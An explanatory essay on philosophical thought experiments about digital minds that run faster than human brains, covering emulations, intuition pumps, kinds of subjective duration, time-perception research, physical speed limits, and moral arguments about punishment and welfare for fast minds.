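# Thought experiments about accelerated digital minds as intuition pumps

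## Fast digital minds and the idea of an intuition pump

Philosophers who write about artificial minds often ask readers to imagine a digital mind that thinks far faster than a human, then draw a conclusion about welfare, consciousness or power from the readers' reactions. In this literature, a digital mind is one realised by a program running on computer hardware. Philosophers dispute whether such a mind could be conscious, and many of the thought experiments suppose that it could.

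A short example comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone copies a human brain into software and runs the copy a thousand times faster than the original. Through a video camera the copy watches a person drop a coffee mug. While the mug is still falling, the copy finishes the morning newspaper and sends off a few emails. One second on the clock corresponds to about 17 minutes for the copy. (A mug falls from a table in roughly four tenths of a second, so the copy has six or seven minutes, which is enough if it was already near the end of the paper.)

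To get anywhere with this story the reader has to accept several things:

- Someone could copy into software whatever it is about a brain that makes it work as it does.
- The copy is conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state this openly as a supposition.
- Running the copy faster changes nothing else about it.
- A thousand times as much processing in a second amounts to a thousand times as much time from the copy's own side.

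They draw the modest conclusion from the mug example that the time measured by a clock can differ from the time that passes for the subject. They then ask whether a four-year prison sentence for such a copy should last four years by the clock or four of its own, and they state, but do not argue for, the principle that the subject's own time counts. The mug example does not support that principle, since nothing good or bad happens to the copy while it reads.

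### Emulations and substrate neutrality

An emulation, which many writers call an upload, is a digital mind made by copying the functional structure of a particular brain into software. Descriptions of the process usually begin with a very detailed scan of the brain and end with a program that behaves as the brain did. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says he has no settled view on whether the program would be the same person as the original.

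Substrate neutrality is the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. If it is true, a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious. Functionalists about consciousness accept this view, while biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If the biological theorists are right, an emulation has no experiences at any speed.

Chalmers argues that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that two systems with the same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. Being a computer is invariant in this way, because a simulated computer is a computer. Many other properties are not, such as wetness, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

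Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a conscious person's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time, where each part does exactly what its neuron did. The person behaves as before. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade out or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, the person would at some point have badly degraded experience but sincerely report that nothing had changed, and he finds it hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own mind. He concludes that consciousness probably stays, even after every neuron has been replaced.

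A biological theorist can resist the argument at the fading step by accepting that such people would be wrong about themselves. Chalmers grants that this is logically possible. He also assumes that a perfect functional copy can exist, which is false if neurons do something that no computer can simulate. The argument also covers only copies that run at normal speed, since a silicon neuron running a thousand times too fast would not work properly with its living neighbours. Extending it to fast minds requires a further, plausible premise that speeding up the whole system evenly preserves the relevant organisation.

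Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is silicon and the other carbon. Readers easily confuse this moral principle with substrate neutrality, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that it does not imply that a computer could be conscious. It concerns how we should treat a conscious emulation if one ever exists.

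### Dennett's term and the test that goes with it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the phrase "intuition pump" in *The milk of human intentionality* (Dennett, 1980), a commentary on an article by John Searle. Searle had described the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and had concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett objected to the way the story worked on its readers. He used "intuition pump" to mean a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuitive judgement, mainly to persuade people of something its author already believes.

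Dennett did not object to intuition pumps as such, but he thought Searle had misused one, and in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books he recalled having called Searle's article "sophistry". Some readers understandably took "intuition pump" as an insult. Dennett went on to use the term neutrally, for good and bad thought experiments alike, and in 2013 he put it in the title of a book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. The neutral sense is the useful one here. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen applies the term to a case about digital reproductions of conscious experiences, grants that many people find the case persuasive, and then tries to rebut it.

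The test came in *The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology that Dennett edited with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They suggested treating a thought experiment as a machine with knobs and turning each one to see whether the intuition survives. For the Chinese Room, the knobs included the system's material, how finely it copies a brain, its physical size and its speed. If the intuition disappears when someone turns a knob that ought to be irrelevant, then that knob's setting, rather than the official argument, was producing the intuition.

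The mug story also has knobs, meaning details that can be changed. The speed-up factor (how many times faster the digital mind runs than the brain it is compared with) could be two, a million, or less than one. The fast mind could be a living brain sped up by an impossible drug, and a toothache could replace the newspaper. Unplugging the camera may be the most revealing change. The copy then can't see the mug fall, and nothing outside it seems slow, but it does exactly as much processing each second. A reader who now feels less sure that the copy is living through 17 minutes was probably responding to the contrast with the mug.

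An intuition that passes the test may still be false, since a prejudice can also be stable. Answering Searle in The New York Review of Books in 1995, Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed it to be false. By Dennett's account, Searle held that no theory may contradict such intuitions. Turning the knobs cannot settle that dispute, but it can show that an intuition depends on something its owner never meant to rely on.

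### From von Baer's lecture to computers

The idea of a fast mind predates computers. In October 1860 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer gave a lecture to open the Russian Entomological Society, which he later reprinted in a collection of his speeches (von Baer, in *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen*). He estimated that a human being takes in between six and ten impressions a second, and argued that we time everything else by this inner rate. He then imagined changing the rate while the rest of nature stayed the same. A person who now lives to 80 would have the same number of heartbeats and impressions, but over a shorter or longer life.

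| Rate of life in von Baer's lecture | Length of life | How nature would look |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 29 days | The eye can follow a bullet. The moon wanes and seems gone for good. Winter is a story from earlier generations. |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 40 to 42 minutes | Plants never grow and animals never visibly move. Someone born on a summer evening takes the sunset for the end of the world. |
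| 1,000 times slower | 80,000 years | A year passes like eight and three quarter hours. Day and night alternate like a bright minute and a dark half-minute. |
| 1,000,000 times slower | 80 million years (by multiplication; he gives no figure) | There is time for 189 perceptions in a year. The sun is a glowing arc across the sky. |

Von Baer stressed that he had changed only these people's measure of time, and had given them no new senses or powers. This makes his lecture an unusually clean thought experiment, since it varies one factor across four cases. He used it to argue that the slower the observer, the truer their view of nature, because a slow observer sees that only change is permanent in the living world.

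The intuition that slower perception is truer holds at one of von Baer's own settings but fails at the next. Slowing perception improves the view of forests, but people at the slowest setting see the sun as a ring of fire instead of a ball, and von Baer doubts they would have the wit and the instruments to discover their mistake.

Thirty years later, William James (1890) retold the story to American readers in *The Principles of Psychology*. His fast creature notes 10,000 events a second, while we note barely ten, and it lives less than a month. His slow creature experiences winters and summers "like quarters of an hour". That figure is a mistake, since a thousandth of a three-month season is a little over two hours, but the scene is so vivid that readers are unlikely to check.

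Von Baer had mostly asked how the world would look to such beings, though he did infer from pulse rates that rabbits experience more in a given time than cattle. James also considered whether such beings exist, and thought it would be rash to deny that some animals are like this. He quoted Herbert Spencer on the gnat, whose wings make ten or fifteen thousand strokes a second, and which might therefore find a moment much longer than we do. He suggested that hashish may have a similar effect on people to a lesser degree, so that the start of a sentence seems long past before the speaker reaches its end.

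In H. G. Wells's *The New Accelerator* (1901), a professor brews a stimulant that speeds up the heart, lungs, muscles and brain "many thousand times". He and the narrator drink it and stroll through a seaside resort, where a dropped glass hangs in the air and a bee moves at a snail's pace. The narrator feels an "exultant sense of superior advantage" over the frozen crowd, and the professor snatches a neighbour's dog and runs off with it. He moves at two or three miles a second, and friction with the air starts to scorch his trousers brown. He flings the dog away as the drug wears off. Gardner's *A Year in a Day* (1930) uses the same kind of acceleration in a crime story.

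Wells needed a miracle drug to speed people up, and he saw that a fast body would run into physical trouble. An emulated mind has neither problem, because it is a program that can run unchanged on a faster computer. Mogensen notes that electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons do, and that an emulation could conceivably pack many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

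This made speed something that an owner or a court could set, which raised the question of what setting would be right. It also meant that a mind could run fast without dying early. Von Baer's month-long people lived a normal human quantity of life in less time, whereas an emulation that runs a thousand times faster for 80 years gets through 80,000 years' worth of processing. But it also introduced doubt about whether the fast mind is conscious. No reader would question that von Baer's and Wells's fast minds were conscious, because they were human beings. With a computer, the reader has to assume consciousness or rely on an argument for it, like Chalmers's.

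### What writers use fast minds to show

Writers draw three kinds of conclusion from these scenarios, and each kind depends on different premises.

Some of these thought experiments are about what matters morally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether, if a human and a fast emulation are both in pain, we should help the emulation first because it goes through more pain in every second of delay. In 2021, Carl Shulman and Bostrom went much further. As Mogensen reports, they argued, partly on the basis of speed, that digital minds could have superhuman capacities for welfare and could account for the vast majority of all future well-being. Mogensen doubts the inference from subjective duration to welfare. Such conclusions require a conscious subject and an account of which sort of duration makes an experience better or worse.

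Other thought experiments are about what has a mind at all. Von Baer imagined people who live for only 40 minutes. To them, everything in the organic world except their fellow humans would seem lifeless. They would be wrong about every dog and oak tree, purely because of a difference in pace. A philosopher can use a case like this to make us doubt our own judgments about very slow or very fast systems. Because the argument is about how reliable those judgments are, it can succeed even if no emulation would be conscious.

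The remaining kind is about what fast minds could do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that a human mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' worth in eight and a half hours. They use the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, and credit the idea to a 1993 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge. Whether such a mind is conscious doesn't matter here, because an unconscious program that planned and invented at that rate would affect everyone else just as much.

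Some arguments require only that a scenario be possible, while others require that it be likely. One rule says that the duration of a pain, for moral purposes, is exactly its duration in clock time. This rule is meant to hold for every possible subject, so a single coherent case in which it gives the wrong answer refutes it, even if nobody builds the emulation or expects one. But if the conclusion is that parliaments should start rewriting sentencing law for emulations, or that most future welfare will belong to digital minds, it matters a great deal whether such minds are coming, and a coherent story alone gives no reason to think they are.

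Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish fairly well between whether uploading will ever be technologically feasible, which they leave open, and whether an artificial mind's subjective rate of time could differ greatly from ours, which they call "certainly metaphysically and physically possible". That "certainly" seems too strong. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology will accept that a program could run fast but deny that it has any subjective time to speed up. A page later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves class the variable rate among the "metaphysically problematic" properties.

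Confusion usually starts when an essay uses the same story to argue both that a fast digital mind is possible and that one is likely. The wording shifts from "could" to "will" within a few pages, and readers who agreed to imagine the mind for the sake of argument end up treating it as a forecast. A writer who claims only that such a mind is possible needs to describe a consistent case and, if the conclusion depends on the mind being conscious, defend that assumption. Claiming that one is likely also requires evidence that people will learn to copy brains or build comparable minds, that the hardware will be fast enough, and that somebody will have a reason to run the result at a thousand times human speed.

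## Stating what "a thousand times faster" means

The stipulation that an emulation runs a thousand times faster than a brain describes how quickly a program runs. Readers usually take it as a claim about how long things last for the emulation, and "how long" can mean at least four things.

- Objective duration is how long the wait lasts by a clock that travels with her. Her watch shows ten minutes.
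- Processing time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor. Her brain runs at the ordinary human rate, so the factor is one and the answer is again ten minutes. An emulation at a thousand times would get through almost seven days of processing during the same wait.
- Felt duration is how long the wait feels while it is going on. If she is cold and bored, it drags.
- Judged duration is how long she believes it lasted. If a friend asks her afterwards, she might say a quarter of an hour.

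Mogensen specifies a travelling clock because, under special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about how long a pain lasted, but they all agree on what the sufferer's own clock would show. An astronaut who ages one year on a very fast ship while ten years pass on Earth still thinks at the usual rate by her own clock, so she is not a slow mind.

Each of the four durations can differ from the other three. In the table, the pain case comes from Mogensen and the stimulant case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The entries on how time feels to an emulation apply only if the emulation is conscious.

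| Case | Objective duration | Processing time | Felt duration | Judged duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emulation at 1,000 times, living in a simulated world that runs at the same rate | 1 second | 17 minutes | Like an ordinary 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| An emulation that has always run at 1,000 times and always watched the real world, with a wall clock in view | 1 second | 17 minutes | Neither fast nor slow | 1 second |
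| A person on a stimulant who keeps an eye on her watch | 1 hour | 1 hour | More than an hour | 1 hour |
| A person in pain who misjudges the time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

### Which duration the authors mean

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective time" in a sense that amounts to processing time. They expressly distinguish it from a subject's estimate or perception of how fast time flows, which is often wrong. A stimulant such as cocaine can make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the drug probably leaves the brain's basic computations running at about their normal speed but makes the brain jump between thoughts more often, with less subjective time for each. On that view, an hour on cocaine is still an hour of subjective time.

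Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) defines duration as wall-clock time multiplied by speed of computation. A computation that takes an hour at normal speed takes half an hour at double speed, so its duration is one hour in both cases. Bostrom and Shulman add that the two runs generate the same quantity and quality of subjective experience. This is a substantial claim about consciousness rather than part of the definition, and they offer it "very tentatively", along with the rest of their propositions.

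Mogensen is concerned with felt duration. He grants that time probably seems neither fast nor slow to a mind perceiving the world in its usual way, whatever its speed. That makes it hard to say what "more felt time" could mean for a hummingbird or an emulation. He suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, then asking whether that feature normally has a different value in other kinds of mind. One candidate is how finely perception separates events. Humans see a light as steady when it flashes about 60 times a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at up to 146 times a second. If finer perception makes time feel slow, the bird may ordinarily experience more felt time in an hour than we do.

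Mogensen reads Shulman and Bostrom's 2021 argument about the welfare of digital minds as relying on felt duration. Judging by the 2023 formula, Shulman and Bostrom seem to have meant processing time, or to have assumed that the two go together. A critic has to address both, since an objection to one may not apply to the other, and Mogensen does answer the argument from computation separately. Bostrom and Yudkowsky likewise mean processing time when they use the moral principle that an experience's subjective duration is what counts.

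A speed-up factor also needs a baseline. For an emulation, the obvious baseline is the brain it copies. A digital mind of some other design has no original, so it may be unclear what a thousand times faster would mean for it. Mogensen raises a similar worry about comparing amounts of conscious thinking across very different minds. He likens the comparison to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An emulation is therefore the safer choice for a writer who needs an exact factor.

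### Felt and judged duration in people

Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration, but some have also measured how fast time seems to pass. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, had 14 students and 13 older people carry smartphones that sounded an alert eight times a day for five weekdays. At each alert, the participants estimated the length of three sounds, none longer than 1.65 seconds, and tried to produce sounds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds by pressing on the screen. They then rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, and answered questions about their mood and what they were doing.

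Time seemed to go faster when people were happy and slower when they were sad. Neither mood predicted how they did on the timing tasks, and their ratings of time's speed had no detectable relation to their estimates of duration. This is decent evidence that felt and judged duration differ, but some of the difference may arise because participants timed short sounds and rated how fast time was passing in their lives at that moment. Droit-Volet and Wearden call for more studies before anyone treats the absence of a link as definite.

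In *Emotional pictures and time*, Bratzke (2026) avoided the problem by asking both questions about the same kind of event. He showed 87 people pictures for two, four or six seconds each. They judged how long each picture had lasted in one half of the experiment and how quickly time had passed in the other. Time seemed to pass faster during the more arousing pictures, yet the average estimates of duration were almost identical, at 3.60 and 3.59 seconds. Bratzke had left out the most extreme images, and some earlier studies found that emotion shifts estimates of duration.

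The two are related, however. In *Do "auditory" and "visual" time really feel the same?*, Bratzke (2025) had 67 people judge tones and blue squares lasting up to five seconds. The slower time seemed to pass, the longer people thought the stimulus had lasted, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* reports a similar link in a memory task, although task difficulty and people's success affected the two judgements differently. Felt and judged duration thus seem to be related but distinct, at least over short periods, so establishing one in a thought experiment does not establish the other.

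People who have survived accidents often report that everything happened in slow motion, which sounds more like being a fast mind than any other human experience. If a person's whole mind sped up, she should be able to see things that normally flash past too quickly. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested this by dropping volunteers backwards off a tower. The volunteers fell 31 metres into a net in 2.49 seconds.

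Each volunteer wore a forearm display that alternated between a number and its negative image. Anyone can read the number when the alternation is slow, but above a certain rate the two images blend into a uniform field. The experimenters found each person's limit on the ground, then shortened the cycle by six milliseconds, so that only someone with faster than normal vision should have been able to read the number during the fall.

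Seven volunteers also estimated the length of the fall by imagining it while using a stopwatch. Their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds after watching someone else drop and 2.96 seconds, or 36% longer, after their own drop. The 36% difference exaggerates their error, since their estimates were 13% below the true time for the other person and 19% above it for themselves. If their vision had sped up by the same 36%, they should have scored about 79% on the numbers, but they did no better than people who had stayed on the ground.

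Stetson and colleagues conclude that the slowing is an effect of memory. Frightening events may leave richer memories, which make the events seem longer in hindsight. The stopwatch sample was small, and participants judged the fall's length only after landing, so how long it felt at the time remains open. Arstila (2012), in *Time Slows Down during Accidents*, proposes instead that thought speeds up in an emergency while vision does not, so outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this explanation attractive. The display could not have detected faster thought, because it tested only vision.

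On either account, a car crash is a poor guide to life as a fast emulation. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, with a good enough camera, would read the numbers easily, but no one has shown that human vision speeds up at all during a crash.

### Checking the arithmetic

Processing time is easy to calculate, and anyone who builds or borrows one of these examples should do so.

| | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
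|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time in one clock second | 16 min 40 s | 2 h 47 min | 11.6 days |
| Clock time for a year of processing | 8 h 46 min | 53 min | 31.6 s |
| Processing time while a cup falls one metre | 7.5 min | 75 min | 5.2 days |
| Distance light travels in one second of processing time | 300 km | 30 km | 300 m |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's numbers are correct, except that a millennium at a million times normal speed takes 8 hours and 46 minutes, slightly more than their eight and a half hours.

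Bostrom's later version of the mug story contains a mistake. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the mug is a teacup and the speed-up factor is 10,000. A friend drops the cup, and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap (quoted in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*).

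Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience as 75 minutes. For the fall to seem to take three hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up, or the mind would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed. The other figures in the passage are fine. Bostrom's emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and four hours at 10,000 times human speed is about four and a half years.

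The mistake doesn't affect his point, since 75 minutes is still a very long time to watch a cup fall. The replacement cup is a bigger problem, because if the shop's website takes half a second to respond, the emulation waits 83 minutes for the page, and the old cup hits the carpet before it loads.

### Sealed and connected minds

The falling cup seems to hang in the air only if the accelerated mind is watching the physical world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that an upload might live in a virtual reality instead, and there the effect disappears. In a sealed simulation, the mind, its body and the clocks and cups around it all belong to one program. A faster computer speeds them all up together, so a simulated cup still takes four tenths of a simulated second to reach the floor. The emulation cannot tell from anything it observes whether it is running at a thousand times human speed or a thousandth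 of human speed, or whether somebody switched the computer off for a weekend between two of its thoughts.

A connected mind meets the mismatch wherever it deals with the outside. At a thousand times:

- An ordinary camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers a new picture every 33 seconds of processing time. The emulation sees about a dozen stills of the falling mug. Smooth slow motion at the same frame rate would take a camera with 30,000 frames a second.
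- The A above middle C, at 440 vibrations a second, becomes one vibration every 2.3 seconds, far too low to hear as a note. Speech is inaudible unless some device records it and plays it back faster.
- A robot arm that takes half a second to reach for a cup takes more than eight minutes.
- If a human friend answers an email within the hour, the answer arrives after six weeks.

These details can change a reader's reaction without changing the speed of the mind. Someone who pities a fast emulation in a prison cell may be reacting to the six weeks between letters, and might feel differently if the emulation shared its simulation with others running at the same speed. The sealed version is better for a thought experiment about speed alone, because the emulation's experiences can be the same however fast it runs. A thought experiment about what fast minds could do to the rest of us needs a connection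 to the outside world, which brings delays.

It is also unclear whether a connected mind would keep finding the world slow. A copy that remembers life at human speed would surely notice the difference on its first day. A mind that had never known another pace might not, just as people don't usually feel that clouds move too slowly.

### The limit set by light

Light travels at the same speed however fast a mind runs. It covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so for a mind running a million times faster than normal, it covers only 300 metres in one subjective second. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum essay, describes this as a drop in the subjective speed of light and calls the effect "time dilation". The name is a little misleading, because the emulation's computer is stationary and a clock beside it shows the same time as every other clock in the building.

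At a million times human speed, two emulations on computers 385 metres apart would have a delay of 1.3 seconds each way in their own time, about the same as a radio signal between the Earth and the Moon. On the same scale, a signal from London to New York would take at least five hours, and one to the far side of the planet more than eighteen. Minds this fast would have to run on computers close together to hold a normal conversation.

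The same limit applies inside a single mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and infer that a brain could run a million times faster without shrinking. Light is two million times faster than those fibres, so an artificial brain of the same size and layout could run at most about two million times faster before signals on its longest connections fell behind.

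Sandberg (2018) describes other physical limits on computation, including a quantum limit on how quickly a system with a given energy can move from one distinguishable state to another. One joule allows roughly 6 × 10³³ such changes a second, so the speed of light is the tighter constraint in these scenarios.

The maximum speedup falls as the hardware grows. If the computer fills a hall 15 metres across, about a hundred times the width of a brain, and signals have to cross it as they would cross a brain, the limit is about 20,000 times. Engineers could raise that limit by placing closely connected parts side by side. A computer running a mind a thousand times faster than a brain could be up to 300 metres across.

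## Setting out the moral argument from fast minds

An emulation could run a thousand times faster than a brain and still be well within the physical limits. If it is in pain for one minute of clock time, it does as much processing in that minute as a brain does in 16 hours and 40 minutes. People who make the moral argument from fast minds count this as 16 hours and 40 minutes of suffering, and conclude that the emulation has a far stronger claim to help than a human who is in the same pain for one minute.

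### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the moral step as the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. In cases "where the duration of an experience is ...", they write, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They use "subjective duration" to mean processing time.

The word "basic" limits the principle to cases in which duration matters for its own sake. A hospital that wants patients out of pain quickly because it needs the beds cares about clock time, which is consistent with the principle.

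Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer the principle, without arguing for it, as an example of the kind of claim an ethics of digital minds might need. Existing norms don't settle the matter, because human brains all run at about the same rate, so nobody has had to choose between the two measures. Even if we agree to treat an emulation as we would treat a human in the same situation, we still have to decide whether a year in that situation means a calendar year or a year of processing.

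The principle is still attractive. Even Mogensen, who argues against giving felt duration any moral weight of its own, grants that we naturally judge how well a life goes from the perspective of whoever is living it. That seems to favour the time the subject experiences over the time on an external clock.

### A prison sentence and a painkiller

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's first case is the emulation with a four-year prison sentence. The court has to decide which four years it meant.

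| Speed-up factor | If the sentence is four years by the clock | If the sentence is four years of processing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 years of processing | 35 hours by the clock |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million years of processing | 2 minutes 6 seconds by the clock |

Most readers will probably find 4,000 years monstrous for a crime that deserves four. But many will also feel that 35 hours is too short, and the principle does not explain why. Processing time looks like the right measure if prison is meant to take four years of life from the offender. But prison also keeps offenders away from their victims, and 35 hours does that for less than a weekend. A human prisoner also misses four years of other people's lives, perhaps including most of a child's time at primary school, while an emulation that serves 35 hours misses a day and a half.

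In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's other, simpler case, a fast AI and a human are both in pain. Suppose the AI runs at a thousand times human speed, both pains are equally intense, and a technician can treat only one patient at a time and needs a minute for each. Treating the human first leaves the AI in pain for another 16 hours and 40 minutes of processing, while treating the AI first leaves the human in pain for one more minute. Under the principle, the technician should treat the AI first. If the badness of pain is proportional to its intensity, the human's pain would have to be a thousand times as intense as the AI's for the two waits to be equally bad.

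Some readers will suggest pausing the AI while the technician treats the human. This would be sensible in a real clinic, but it avoids the moral question, so anyone who uses the case has to stipulate that nobody can pause or slow the program. Earlier thought experiments did not need this stipulation because the fast minds in them were people.

### Roache on speeding up a prisoner

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long a prison sentence should last for a mind that happens to be fast. In her 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered whether a state might deliberately speed up a prisoner's mind to fit a longer punishment into less time.

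Roache wrote the post on the day a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved, beaten and killed. She called the punishment "almost laughably inadequate". Assuming for this case that retributive punishment is appropriate, she considered four technologies that might make it more severe: longer lifespans, mind uploading, ways of making time seem to drag, and robot prison officers. She calculated that an uploaded prisoner running a million times faster than normal could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours, and that a few more hours would add several centuries of rehabilitation.

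Her list separates processing time from felt duration, which people easily confuse. Uploading would give the prisoner more processing time. A monotonous prison, designed using research on time perception, would make time feel longer to an ordinary brain running at normal speed.

Roache saw that the uploading option depends on unsettled questions about personal identity. If scanning a brain only copies it, the state would be punishing a copy. If the scan destroys the brain, the state may have killed the prisoner instead of moving them to a computer. She had "serious doubts" that anyone would ever resolve these questions well enough to make uploading a workable punishment.

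Many people nevertheless took the post as a proposal. After an interview in the magazine Aeon and wide press coverage, a reply on the same Oxford blog, *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, referred to Roache's "approbation" of such technology. She answered in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of the methods and was not proposing to reform criminal justice. She wanted to know whether punishment has to be unpleasant, what makes it inhumane, and whether sentences should grow as lifespans do. When a commenter pointed out that the original post had compared thirty years in prison to "a walk in the park", she accepted that the post was much more emotional than her usual writing.

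If the uploaded prisoner is a tax evader instead of one of Daniel's killers, readers mostly lose their appetite for a thousand-year sentence. Their anger about a real murder was producing a reaction that the speed-up factor seemed to produce.

A commenter called David also objected under the first post that whips and racks are already available if we think criminals should suffer as much as their victims did, and that the new technology is irrelevant if we don't. Roache replied that some punishments may be harsher than today's harshest sentences without being inhumane, and that technology might offer ways to impose them. David's objection still seems right about speed, because a faster computer would make a thousand-year sentence cheap and quick to administer but wouldn't affect whether anybody deserves one.

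Roache also noticed that a longer punishment isn't always a harsher one, since many American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment. Likewise, a thousand extra years of processing make an emulation worse off only if those years are bad to live through.

### How speed becomes a claim on resources

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020 draft; Mogensen cites the 2021 version) applies the idea to good lives as well as bad ones. It introduces the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The concept comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that a utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything.

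Speed is one of nine routes by which they think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Their argument from speed goes roughly like this:

1. Computer hardware switches states and carries signals far faster than neurons do.
2. Given enough hardware, a digital mind with humanlike abilities could therefore think thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions.
3. Such a mind would live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.
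4. Subjective time is the correct measure of how much well-being someone gains from a longer life.
5. So a calendar year of support could do far more good for a fast digital mind than for a human.

For the fourth step, Shulman and Bostrom cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had expressly declined to argue for it. *The subject in subjective time*, a forum essay on how to add up welfare over time, criticizes writers for usually stating without argument that subjective time is what we should care about.

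To be sound, the argument also needs one meaning of "subjective" that makes both the third and fourth steps true, but the meaning can shift between them. If the word means processing time, the third step is simple arithmetic, but the fourth needs a defence, because it isn't obvious why an amount of computation should measure well-being. If it means felt duration, the fourth step sounds natural, but the third becomes a claim about how time feels to an emulation, which nobody can infer from the speed of its computer.

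To see how much depends on the fourth step, suppose a charity has £2 million to spend on one year of support. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be much cheaper to support than humans, and they expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, since running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware. In this example, a year of support costs an invented £20,000 for a human, £2,000 for an emulation at normal speed and £2 million for one at a thousand times normal speed. Everyone is equally happy per unit of processing time.

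| What £2 million buys for one calendar year | Total clock time lived | Total processing time lived |
|---|---|---|
| Support for 100 humans | 100 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 emulations at normal speed | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| One emulation at 1,000 times normal speed | 1 year | 1,000 years |

The fast emulation gains ten times as much processing time as the hundred humans together, but only a hundredth as much clock time, which makes it by far the worst option on that measure. The thousand slower emulations gain more than the humans on either measure, so the case for supporting them doesn't depend on the principle.

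Judging by the table, speed also adds nothing to total welfare that copying could not. If cost rises in proportion to speed, one mind at a thousand times normal speed is no better value than a thousand minds at normal speed, and Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increase in speed to cost more as the hardware approaches its limits. They think speed matters because the benefit can go to somebody who already exists, and some moral views give more weight to helping existing people than to creating new ones. A rich emulation could buy itself a thousand more years of subjective life within a single calendar year, which no human can do.

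Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth, so they suggest that giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans could be nearly ideal for both. They don't conclude that humans should hand everything over. Refuting the argument from speed would not refute their other eight routes to super-beneficiary status, which include cheap reproduction and more intense pleasure.

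### Schukraft's analogy with intensity

According to the forum essay, Jason Schukraft comes closest to giving a reason for the principle. In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping humans and animals, he asked whether some animals experience more subjective time than others. He put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%, and estimated that songbirds and honeybees may have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

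Schukraft's argument begins with two subjects who receive the same electric shock, which hurts one of them more. He holds that how bad the pain is for each subject matters morally, while the strength of the current matters only because of its effects. If we measure intensity as the subject feels it, he sees no reason to measure duration by the clock. On his view, the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

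Mogensen replies that the analogy supports a different conclusion. In one example, someone touches a hot stove for half a second, and the burn hurts for twenty minutes but seems to her to hurt for an hour.

| | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | How hot the stove is | Half a second of contact |
| The sensation | How much the burn hurts | Twenty minutes of pain |
| How the sensation seems | How much the burn seems to hurt | An hour, as it seems to her |

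Schukraft's example gives us a reason to care about the sensation rather than the stimulus. Applied to duration, this means counting the twenty minutes of pain, which an ordinary clock can measure, and ignoring the half-second of contact. To justify counting an hour, Schukraft would need to show that we should care how intense a pain seems rather than how intense it is. Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense.

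This is a good reply to the analogy, but Schukraft uses "feels longer" to mean that the subject goes through more subjective moments of pain, not that the subject has a mistaken impression that the pain went on for an hour. If that happens, a pain that feels longer contains more pain. The defence now depends on whether subjective moments exist and whether adding more of them makes a pain worse.

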